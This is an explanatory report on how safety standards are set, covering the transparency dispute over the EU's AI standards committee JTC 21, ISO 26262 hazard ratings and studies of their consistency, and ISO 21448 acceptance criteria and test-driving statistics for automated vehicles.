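The organisations that represent wider interests in European standardisation cannot vote on drafts, but they do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which speaks for smaller firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group that is drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. An ETUC representative leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this work. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, for work on all subjects,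 not only AI.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint of 16 July 2025 covered experts' affiliations and minutes. It also asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups and to make consultants name their clients. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

The European Commission replied that its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge would be lost. This is a good argument against copying the rule, but it does not explain why the public should not know whom the experts work for. The Commission repeated that it did not have this information. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because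 a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Releasing preparatory documents, it said, would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

Campaigners and officials also read the committee's code of conduct differently. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission quoted, applies this to people using information they received that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. This is closer to the usual rule for a private seminar than to a ban on naming members, but one participant from a non-profit organisation believed the rules barred them from discussing who was on the committee.

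The inquiry then narrowed to transparency. On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sent a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asking for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. She noted that the Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

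The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), says the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society's participation, and reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, emphasised that request in its headline.

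The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that large companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the minutes remain closed unless CEN and CENELEC agree to open them.

### Did attendance change the text?

Membership counts show who could have influenced a standard. To show that members changed a hazard's status, someone would need two successive drafts, the first with a requirement about the hazard and the second with only a recommendation, and the comment that caused the change. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work.

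*A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) draws on attendance at JTC 21 group meetings, data on participants and interviews with 16 standardisation experts. Interviewees from large and small companies, and from public and private organisations, described different experiences. They agreed that the system is complicated and its processes hard to understand, that too few experts are available for AI standards, and that the committee is a diplomatic arena with geopolitical and economic stakes. Many were highly critical. These findings explain why a newcomer might fail to get a requirement adopted, but they do not identify a case where this happened for these reasons.

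An anonymous expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying by technology companies often limited SC 42's standards to recommendations. The expert was well placed to know, but cited no clause or draft that anyone could check.

Weak requirements also have a less sinister explanation. In her 2025 doctoral thesis, Gornet argues that even seemingly technical definitions involve values, and that standards organisations keep their standards general to avoid hard normative choices about matters such as fairness. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, also doubted that these organisations have the expertise or legitimacy to make such choices. If they are right, even a committee with no company representatives might decline to specify how much bias is too much. Gornet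 also thinks that multinationals have too much influence, and the two explanations are compatible, because a committee that finds a decision awkward will welcome a member's wording that avoids it.

The large companies lost the best-documented dispute in JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's source, American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the European item. Other experts objected that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. They also disliked the definition of risk in the ISO and IEC standards, which they thought would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

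This definition affects which hazards can block a release. If "risk" means risk to the organisation, a recruitment system that discriminates against older applicants is a problem to the extent it might cost the company money. The difference was one of the Commission's reasons for requesting a new European standard. The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the argument delayed the start of work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that delay was the aim, though they offered no proof.

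The Commission's review also discourages vague wording. Its checklist for harmonised standards calls for text clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. A sentence that let the manufacturer choose any braking limit should fail this check. When about a dozen officials reviewed the AI drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

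Better evidence on commercial influence comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards and keeps its drafts and mailing lists public. *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, examines why the IETF's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was, and compared proposed standards with documents the IETF published only for information. More commercial groups took longer over the standards, where companies had something to lose, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to these conflicts of interest. The study measured how long standards took rather than how strict they were, and it concerned product compatibility, so it supports the account of the 42001 delay better than it supports claims about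 weakened safety rules.

The IETF's open records also include a proposed requirement that failed. While drafting HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, a working group debated whether to require encryption, which would have stopped eavesdroppers from reading the traffic. According to the group's FAQ, it had no consensus for the requirement after extensive discussion, and the 2015 standard left encryption optional. The makers of the main browsers then supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so websites still had to encrypt to use it with those browsers.

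## Rating a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that ISO 26262 requires, the developer's engineers judge the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazardous event, then look up the resulting level in a table that the committee wrote. ISO 26262 has no fixed limit, unlike the hypothetical shuttle standard.

### From the item to the hazardous event

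The engineers first define the item, which is the system or function they will analyse. It must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. On the hospital shuttle, the item could be automatic braking, with its laser scanner, computer and brakes. The definition covers what the item does, where it ends and what it assumes about the rest of the vehicle. Kemmann (2015) concludes in *SAHARA*, a doctoral thesis on the method, that engineers must not split a system into simple functions and analyse each in isolation.

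Next they list the ways the item can malfunction and describe each hazard as someone could observe it in the whole vehicle. For example, the hazard is that the shuttle fails to slow down, not that a valve is stuck. They also list the situations the shuttle operates in, such as driving along an empty service road or approaching the crossing at the main entrance. A hazard combined with a situation is a hazardous event. A brake failure on the empty road might hurt nobody, but the same failure at the crossing could kill a patient.

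*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) states that the engineers rate each event as if the item had no safety mechanisms of its own. A backup brake circuit inside the item therefore does not lower the rating. The rating determines how dependable the backup has to be.

### The three judgements

For each hazardous event, the engineers choose a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

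| Class | Severity: how bad is the harm? | Exposure: how often does the situation arise? | Controllability: can people avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low: less than once a year for most drivers | Simply controllable: at least 99% usually can |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: a few times a year for most drivers | Normally controllable: at least 90% usually can |
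| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% usually can |
| 4 | Not used | High: almost every drive | Not used |

For severity, the standard's informative annex refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 to 6. An event is rated S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, and S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of grade 3 or above. Trauma specialists usually grade a broken hip at 3, so the standing passenger's fall would be S2 if more than 10% of such falls broke a hip.

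Exposure rates how likely the situation is, not how often the brakes fail. Kemmann explains that the method leaves out the failure rate because developing the item to the required level is supposed to make failures rare enough. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a review of a draft of the standard for the US government's Volpe Center, lists this omission among the standard's strengths. Software faults come from design errors, which have no failure rate to look up.

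*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that engineers can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. Suppose the shuttle passes the main entrance on every 15-minute trip and spends 20 seconds there. Its exposure is E4 by frequency but E3 by duration, because 20 seconds is about 2% of operating time, within the 1% to 10% band. The border between "a few times a year" and "once a month" is also unclear, as the same paper points out, so a situation that arises eight times a year could be placed in either category.

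Controllability covers the driver and anyone else who could prevent the harm, such as a pedestrian who could jump clear. The percentages are usually more precise than the evidence for them, because a team seldom has a trial showing that 91% of people, rather than 88%, would get out of the way.

### The table and the sum behind it

If any of the three classes is 0, the event needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Otherwise the engineers read the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from this table.

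| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach's shortcut for reproducing the whole table is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

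Adding the exposure and controllability ratings amounts to multiplying probabilities, because each step is worth roughly a factor of ten. By duration, E4 means more than 10% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%. Up to 1% of people fail to avoid the harm in C1, and up to 10% in C2. Severity has no comparable unit, so the committee made a value judgement when it gave the step from "survival probable" to "survival uncertain" the same weight as a tenfold change in likelihood.

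Suppose the brakes fail as the shuttle approaches a patient crossing the road at the main entrance. The engineers judge that the collision could kill (S3), that people cross in front of the shuttle on almost every trip (E4), and that fewer than 90% of them would get out of the way in time (C3). The sum is 10, so the event gets ASIL D.

A second team instead describes the situation as a patient stepping out from behind a parked ambulance in heavy rain. That happens a few times a year, so exposure falls to E2, the sum to 8 and the level to B. If the team also argues that 99% of patients would hear the shuttle and step back, controllability becomes C1, the sum falls to 6, and the event drops to QM, even though the shuttle is unchanged and the collision could still kill the patient.

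ISO 26262 prohibits the first of these moves. Kemmann quotes the 2011 edition, under which the level of detail in the list of situations must not lead to "an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". Kemmann takes this to mean that a situation should contain only the conditions necessary for the hazard to become an accident. The shuttle can hit a patient without rain or an ambulance, so neither belongs in the description. The claim about hearing the shuttle is factual, and a reviewer could ask for evidence.

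### What a level obliges the developer to do

For every event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the shuttle shall brake when a person is in its path". If they merge similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among them. The requirements, hardware and software that serve the goal inherit its level. The developer can lower the level of individual parts by using two sufficiently independent parts that each meet the goal on their own.

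Higher levels require more rigorous work. The examples below combine hardware targets from Schildbach with software testing methods from the 2011 edition, as reproduced in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Level | Target for random hardware failures | Injecting faults into the software | Comparing the code with its design model |
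|---|---|---|---|
| QM | None | No ISO 26262 requirement | No ISO 26262 requirement |
| A | None | Recommended | Recommended |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | Recommended | Recommended |
| C | 1 in 10 million hours | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| D | 1 in 100 million hours | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Schildbach regards the hardware figures as development goals that finished systems far outperform. He considers the figures too high to make automated vehicles acceptable.

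Carmakers can sell cars with functions rated ASIL D if they have done the work that the level requires. Ordinary cars have many such functions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives inadvertent airbag deployment and some kinds of unwanted braking and steering as examples of ASIL D events. An event at this level blocks release when the developer cannot show that it has met the safety goal with the required rigour.

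An event rated QM cannot block a release under ISO 26262, because the standard requires nothing beyond the company's normal quality management. The boundary between QM and ASIL A therefore matters more for blocking than any other in the table. Rating an event as ASIL B instead of D reduces the team's work, but the event is still subject to the standard's additional requirements.

The method also rates each hazard separately. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes industry developers as trying to ensure that no individual hazard creates an unreasonable risk. The table has no step for adding up the risk from fifty hazards each rated QM.

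### Twelve practitioners rate a pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether different engineers reach the same rating. They recruited 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. Nine worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research, and all came from Europe or North America.

The vehicle was a driverless pod, closely resembling the hospital shuttle, with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The participants rated two hazardous events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it shouldn't. They sat in three groups of four and had to agree on severity, exposure and controllability for both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. The organisers shuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept one moderator at each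 table.

Before the third round, the organisers handed out rules for severity and controllability. The severity rules used the type of obstacle and the speeds of the pod and the obstacle. The controllability rules used the pod's speed, its emergency deceleration, the distance to the obstacle and the time to collision. Participants could interpret the rules, but the organisers told them not to question their validity. The organisers gave no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4.

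| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group would have left the collision to ordinary quality management (QM), while the other two demanded the second-strictest level in the standard. All three groups rated the severity of the injuries S3. With S3, a QM rating requires exposure and controllability to add up to no more than 3, or one of them to be 0. The group that chose QM must therefore have thought that the situation was rare, that people could easily escape it, or both.

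The rules had a mixed effect. Khastgir and colleagues report that they reduced variation, and the ratings for unintended braking converged in the last round. But in round 3, the first with rules, all three groups disagreed about both events. The collision ratings appear to converge only because of that single QM in round 2. The groups were two levels apart in round 1, before they had any rules, and still two levels apart in round 4. Disagreement about controllability increased for both events once the groups had rules.

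Even the agreement on unintended braking was partly luck. In round 4, two groups rated its severity as S1 and the third as S2, yet all three gave it ASIL A. The third group must have chosen a lower class for exposure or controllability, which cancelled the difference. For the collision, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings, although the organisers had expected no disagreement about exposure.

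Two of the three groups said afterwards that rules made the process more objective. The third objected that the rules were open to interpretation. The organisers had shortened them for the workshop, leaving out the type of collision, so participants made their own assumptions about it. Some of the rules were also odd. With less than a second to a collision, a pod moving at 11 to 16 km/h counted as easier to control than a slower one.

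The experiment had 12 participants, two events and no statistical test, so it cannot show how often professional teams disagree. Every group rated the events twice before it saw the rules, and no group did all four rounds without them, so practice could explain some of the convergence. The participants also had little information, and several asked for more, whereas a company's team would know where the pod was driving and who was nearby. The experiment does show that experienced people can apply the same table to the same one-line description and disagree about whether ISO 26262 requires anything.

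### Later and larger tests

Khastgir and colleagues planned further workshops with revised rules. *Objective Approach to Hazard Analysis of Automated Systems in Vehicles*, an invitation on the conference site Automotive IQ, advertised a fourth workshop with the same four-round design. No published replication seems to have followed, so the main experiment on the consistency of ASIL ratings is still a single workshop.

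A larger test comes from industrial machinery, where engineers use similar methods with different scales. Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues collected 299 risk estimates from people in industry and research for *From risks to requirements* (2015). The estimates covered nine cases about mobile work machines and nine about a robot cell. Each participant rated the same case under two machinery standards. One, ISO 13849-1, grades the required performance from "a" to "e", with "e" the strictest.

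In one case, a tractor loader brakes unexpectedly. The standard the researchers took this case from requires no safety function, but 17 of the 19 answers under ISO 13849-1 were "c" or "d". In another case, the 18 participants between them gave every possible answer, from no requirement up to "e". The averages were mostly close to the reference ratings, so the method worked better for the group than for any one person in it, but a manufacturer normally has only one team and gets one answer.

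Malm and colleagues also found that participants matched the reference ratings more often when the case description was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.90 for the work machines and 0.69 for the robot cell. Some of the disagreement, perhaps including some in Khastgir's study, therefore comes from vague descriptions, which a company can fix more easily than differences in judgement.

Reviewers agreed far more often in Wu, Wang and colleagues' *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses of unintended drive force from car industry projects. Safety engineers produced the analyses in workshops, then two others reviewed each one independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries. But the reviewers had trained on the same definitions and difficult examples, and they were checking existing work. Accepting a colleague's C2 rating is easier than arriving at it from a blank form,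 so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well two teams would agree if both started from nothing.

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models described hazards plausibly but rated them badly, and the best configuration matched the engineers' ASIL in 53% of test cases. The models wrongly gave QM to 15% of the cases that engineers had rated A to C, and to 41% when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better. A developer who let one of these nine models rate hazards unchecked would have unknowingly exempted many of them from the standard's requirements.

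### The incentive to rate low

In a survey by Malm and colleagues, 61 respondents, mostly from the machinery sector, estimated the extra cost of raising an existing control system by one safety integrity level. Their estimates averaged about 80%, but varied so widely that the average is only a rough guide. Managers tended to give higher estimates than other staff.

Khastgir and colleagues believe that these costs push the car industry towards lower ASILs and make ratings less consistent. Van Eikema Hommes raised related concerns about competition and legal liability when companies rate the same thing differently. Neither source documents a company that lowered a rating to save money. Malm's participants tended to rate slightly above the reference level, though they had no budget to protect. The incentive is plausible, and the table makes it easy to act on because changing one class by one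 step usually changes the level and needs only a sentence of justification.

ISO 26262 counters this by requiring engineers to choose the higher class for S, E or C whenever there is "reasonable doubt", a rule Schranner and colleagues quote from the 2018 edition. Applied strictly, it would have raised some of the ratings given by Khastgir's groups. But the rule only applies if the engineers have doubts, and the group that chose QM for the collision may have had none.

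Published reference values make exposure ratings harder to dispute. The German car industry association, VDA, used statistics to assign exposure classes to typical driving situations. Driving on a slippery road is E3 in its catalogue, and driving straight ahead on a normal road is E4. A team that wants E2 for a slippery road has to explain why its vehicle is different. The catalogue would help the shuttle's engineers less, since it covers ordinary driving and is unlikely to include a hospital forecourt.

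Engineers can also turn to J2980, from SAE International. Its 2015 edition has a table that links severity to speed and type of collision, so an engineer can look up a side impact at a given speed instead of guessing at the injuries. Khastgir and colleagues criticised that edition for giving no guidance on exposure or controllability, the two ratings that could lower a potentially fatal collision to QM. They also thought the severity table left out relevant factors. SAE has since revised J2980 twice.

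Another check is independent review, which ISO requires for the HARA to prevent misinterpretation and cheating, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag. The reviewer can work for the same company, in a department that does not report to the project's managers. Van Eikema Hommes recommended that reviewers carry out their own hazard analysis as well as judge whether the developer's argument is correct. Khastgir and colleagues considered a second team impractical for the car industry because of the time and staff it would need.

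The evidence supports having a second team repeat the analysis from scratch, at least for events near the border with QM. Reviewers who check finished ratings may agree with them mostly because the ratings are already there, while a second team would expose the kind of disagreement that Khastgir's groups showed. Each of those rounds took 25 minutes for two events, so a company could do this for its dozen most doubtful ratings even if it could not repeat the whole analysis.

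Van Eikema Hommes also suggested two larger changes. The first was to consider rating hazards on severity alone, because exposure is subjective. The shuttle's collision with a patient would then keep the same level however the engineers described the rain. The drawback is that engineers would have to do as much work to address a fatal accident that requires an extraordinary coincidence as one that could happen on any trip. The second suggestion was that government might help standardise the ratings, which would take some of the decision away from the company that pays for the resulting work.

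### Controllability with no driver

ISO 26262 was developed for cars with human drivers, and controllability mostly describes what those drivers can do. If a car's power steering fails, most drivers can still steer by pulling harder. A driverless shuttle has no driver to do this, so Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general for automated vehicles. Nine of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure lead to QM at C1, but only three do at C3.

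The change can mislead a developer who reuses parts. Suppose a supplier rated a brake controller for an ordinary car at S3, E4 and C1, because almost every driver could cope with the failure. That gives ASIL B. In a driverless vehicle, the same severity and exposure combined with C3 give ASIL D, but the part's certificate still lists ASIL B. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns developers about relying on such ratings without checking the assumptions behind them.

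Engineers can still apply the method to a vehicle without a driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders without human supervision. The lack of a driver doesn't automatically make a hazard C3, the least controllable class. The 2011 definition of controllability refers to the timely reaction of "the persons involved", so a team may count a pedestrian who steps back or a passenger who presses the emergency stop. On a hospital campus, many of those people are ill, elderly or on crutches, so the shuttle's engineers would need good evidence before claiming that 90% of them could react in time.

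*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to extend controllability with two factors. Predictability would measure how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. Engineers could test this by watching how pedestrians respond when a shuttle slows down or pulls away. Transferability would measure the system's ability to fall back to a safe state instead of the driver's reaction.

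Transferability is hard to reconcile with the rule that engineers rate an item as if it had no safety mechanisms. If the shuttle's fallback system lowered the rating, the developer would get credit for the fallback before proving that it works, and would then need less proof because of the lower rating.

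## Setting a limit for hazards that arise without a fault

The ratings in ISO 26262 determine how dependable a part must be, so they help little with a hazard that arises when every part works. Suppose the hospital laundry vents steam across the service road, and the shuttle brakes hard because its software misclassifies the steam as a wall. A backup computer running the same software would make the same error. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers this hazard. Under it, the developer sets a limit for the residual risk rather than assigning an ASIL, and then has to show that the shuttle stays within that limit.

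### How a working system causes harm

ISO 21448 calls a weakness in a system's specification or performance a functional insufficiency. On the shuttle, it could be a rule to brake as hard as possible for anything unidentified, or a scanner that gets similar reflections from steam and concrete. The weakness causes no trouble until a triggering condition activates it. Here, steam is the triggering condition and braking is the resulting hazardous behaviour.

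Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of a hazard, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency all rely on the term. The omission matters when teams have to count events. One might record every unnecessary touch of the brakes and another only those that made a passenger stumble, and their test results would look very different.

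Failing to act can also be hazardous behaviour. In an example from Putze and colleagues, an automated car follows a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can barely detect the ice, so the car doesn't drop back. If the ice falls, the car may hit it or swerve into the next lane because its engineers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre.

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For the shuttle, the areas might look like this.

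| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Steam from the laundry makes the shuttle brake hard | Light rain, which the shuttle handled in tests |
| Unknown | The scanner misses a patient wrapped in a foil blanket, which nobody has tried | A cat crosses the road and the shuttle copes, though nobody tested it |

Engineers can redesign the shuttle to handle steam, but they can't address the foil blanket until they discover the problem, and they never know how many such problems remain. A long drive without a harmful event is some evidence about the scenarios nobody thought to list, so statistics matter more here than in the HARA.

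### From a hazard to a test

The developer describes the function, then looks for behaviour that could hurt someone. The developer can set a behaviour aside if every hazard it can cause is one that would do no harm or that people could generally control. Otherwise the developer needs an acceptance criterion.

Engineers don't consider exposure at this stage, so they can't dismiss a hazard because the situation is rare, as the second shuttle team did with its ambulance and heavy rain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies acceptance criteria even to SOTIF hazards rated QM. A hazard too minor to block a release under ISO 26262 can therefore still block one under ISO 21448.

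Putze and colleagues regard the yes-or-no questions as a step backwards from the ASIL and complain that the standard gives no reason for the change. A reason would be welcome, but the questions, though coarser, at least keep doubtful hazards in the process. Their weak point is the phrase "controllable in general", which can exclude a hazard that people usually, but not always, escape.

ISO 21448 gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency brake activates when nothing is in the way. It lists a collision from behind and occupants falling as the resulting hazards. The standard therefore covers the shuttle passenger's broken hip, which appears to be outside the scope of SAE's J2980.

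An acceptance criterion might be "no more than one serious fall per million kilometres". The validation target sets how much testing the developer will do to check this and what result counts as a pass. Once the criterion is set, engineers look for insufficiencies and triggers, change the design where necessary, and plan the tests. They test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones, then review all the evidence and recommend for or against release. After release, they monitor whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

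The committee behind ISO 21448 left the limit to the developer, subject to any law that applies. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's "shall" statements appear only in short, abstract objectives, and that a developer may assess every risk qualitatively, without using numbers. Civil aviation guidance is much stricter and requires failures that could be catastrophic to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In Germany, according to Putze and colleagues, conforming to ISO 21448 is enough to meet the requirement for a state-of-the-art safety assessment of an autonomous vehicle.

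### Four bases for the limit

The standard lists several rationales a developer can use to justify a limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the data that each rationale needs.

| Basis | When the risk is acceptable | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | It is no higher than with a comparable system already in use | Statistics from the market, or the criteria used for established systems |
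| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would take unreasonable effort | Studies of whether further measures are feasible |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | It adds little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | Population statistics |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system prevents more harm than it causes, compared with human drivers | Crash statistics and an analysis of what the system prevents |

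Suppose the staffed minibus on the hospital route injures four passengers a year, and the shuttle would injure three. The shuttle passes the first test and probably the last. But if cheap handrails would cut injuries to one a year, the shuttle fails under ALARP until someone fits them. ALARP also becomes stricter as technology improves, while the limit set by the minibus changes only when someone replaces the minibus.

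MEM comes from railway engineering, which traditionally uses a natural death rate of about 2 in 10,000 a year and allows a new system to add about a twentieth of that. MEM limits the risk to each person, so a patient who rides every day needs a safer shuttle than one who rides once. Its limit doesn't rise when the existing transport is more dangerous, unlike the limits set by comparison with a minibus or human drivers.

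Positive risk balance became influential because a German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) report that the German car industry has since treated this principle as its guide to acceptable safety. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, are the best-known critics of relying on positive risk balance alone.

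Developers tend to start from averages. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), approaches at the time relied heavily on databases of road deaths and studies of everyday driving.

ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency brake that sometimes brakes when it shouldn't. In the example, which uses invented numbers, drivers in a country cover 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 5 million km. False braking must not happen more often than that. This limit is strict because most false braking won't cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues note that it is also generous, because an emergency brake can't prevent all the rear-end collisions it is credited with preventing. A developer can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

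### How far a vehicle has to drive

Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer wants to show by driving that its vehicle meets it. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of driving a given distance without a death would be e^(−rate × distance). The manufacturer keeps driving until that chance falls to 5%, so that a vehicle at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. This gives the formula in the standard's annex:

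distance = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ rate

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the vehicle must drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it meets a limit of one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their best-known figure as 275 million miles, which comes from the same calculation with a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

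A single death in those 300 million miles would reduce the confidence from 95% to about 80%. To allow for one death and keep 95% confidence, the manufacturer has to plan a longer test.

| Deaths allowed | Distance needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million miles |
| 1 | 474 million miles |
| 2 | 630 million miles |

The manufacturer has to choose the row before it starts the test. Suppose it plans for no deaths, one occurs, and it then extends the test to 474 million miles. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. The manufacturer has to start a new test, after changing the system if the event was serious enough.

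The test would also fail many vehicles that are safer than the limit requires. A vehicle twice as safe as the limit has a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. Even one that is ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

The formula assumes that deaths are independent and occur at a constant rate per mile. Koopman and Widen doubt this holds for a fleet in which every car runs the same software. A faulty update could cause a cluster of crashes before anybody could reverse it, and a power cut that turns off traffic lights could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that an update can invalidate a statistically sound safety record. Strictly, a manufacturer that changes the driving software during testing has tested two different vehicles.

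The test driving also has to resemble the driving after release. Three hundred million miles on dry motorways would provide almost no evidence about driving on hospital forecourts. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles. Waymo has since driven far more, but most of those miles came after it opened the service to the public, so they could not have informed the original decision to release it.

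### Shortening the test

Developers can reduce the distance needed by counting an event that is more common than the harm itself. Suppose a car is close behind in half of all false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in a fifth of those. One false braking in ten then causes a collision. If the limit is one collision per 5 million km, the developer can accept one false braking per 500,000 km. The developer then needs 1.5 million km without a false braking, rather than 15 million km without a collision.

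The annex to ISO 21448 uses this method, with probabilities for exposure, controllability and severity. Putze and colleagues found serious problems with it. The annex treats those probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the vehicle. If the shuttle brakes falsely mostly in queues, the car behind will be close far more than half the time. The annex also considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same injury and have to share one limit. A developer who applied the full limit to each of ten behaviours could end up with ten times the acceptable risk.

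Engineers can also split the behaviour into a trigger and a response. They measure how often steam crosses the road, then test separately how often the shuttle brakes for it. They can create steam on a test track a thousand times in a week. The uncertainties of the two measurements add up, so two results at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% confidence together. But this method covers only the triggers that somebody has identified.

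In work funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten road tests, including simulation, redundant sensors and Bayesian statistics. They found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in all of them, and none could fully replace road testing.

Standards drafters have also had to compromise. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that a "similar amount" of real-world driving seemed appropriate for level 2 systems, which need constant supervision, and level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under set conditions. The mileage formula does not support that, since a system without a supervising driver needs a much lower rate of dangerous behaviour. The suggestion makes sense only if most of the evidence for safety comes from other sources, such as track tests and simulation.

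### Which collisions count

The calculation so far assumes that everyone agrees which events to count. Suppose a car ahead of the shuttle stops abruptly and the shuttle hits it. Either the shuttle was following too closely, or the other driver did something no reasonable designer would have allowed for.

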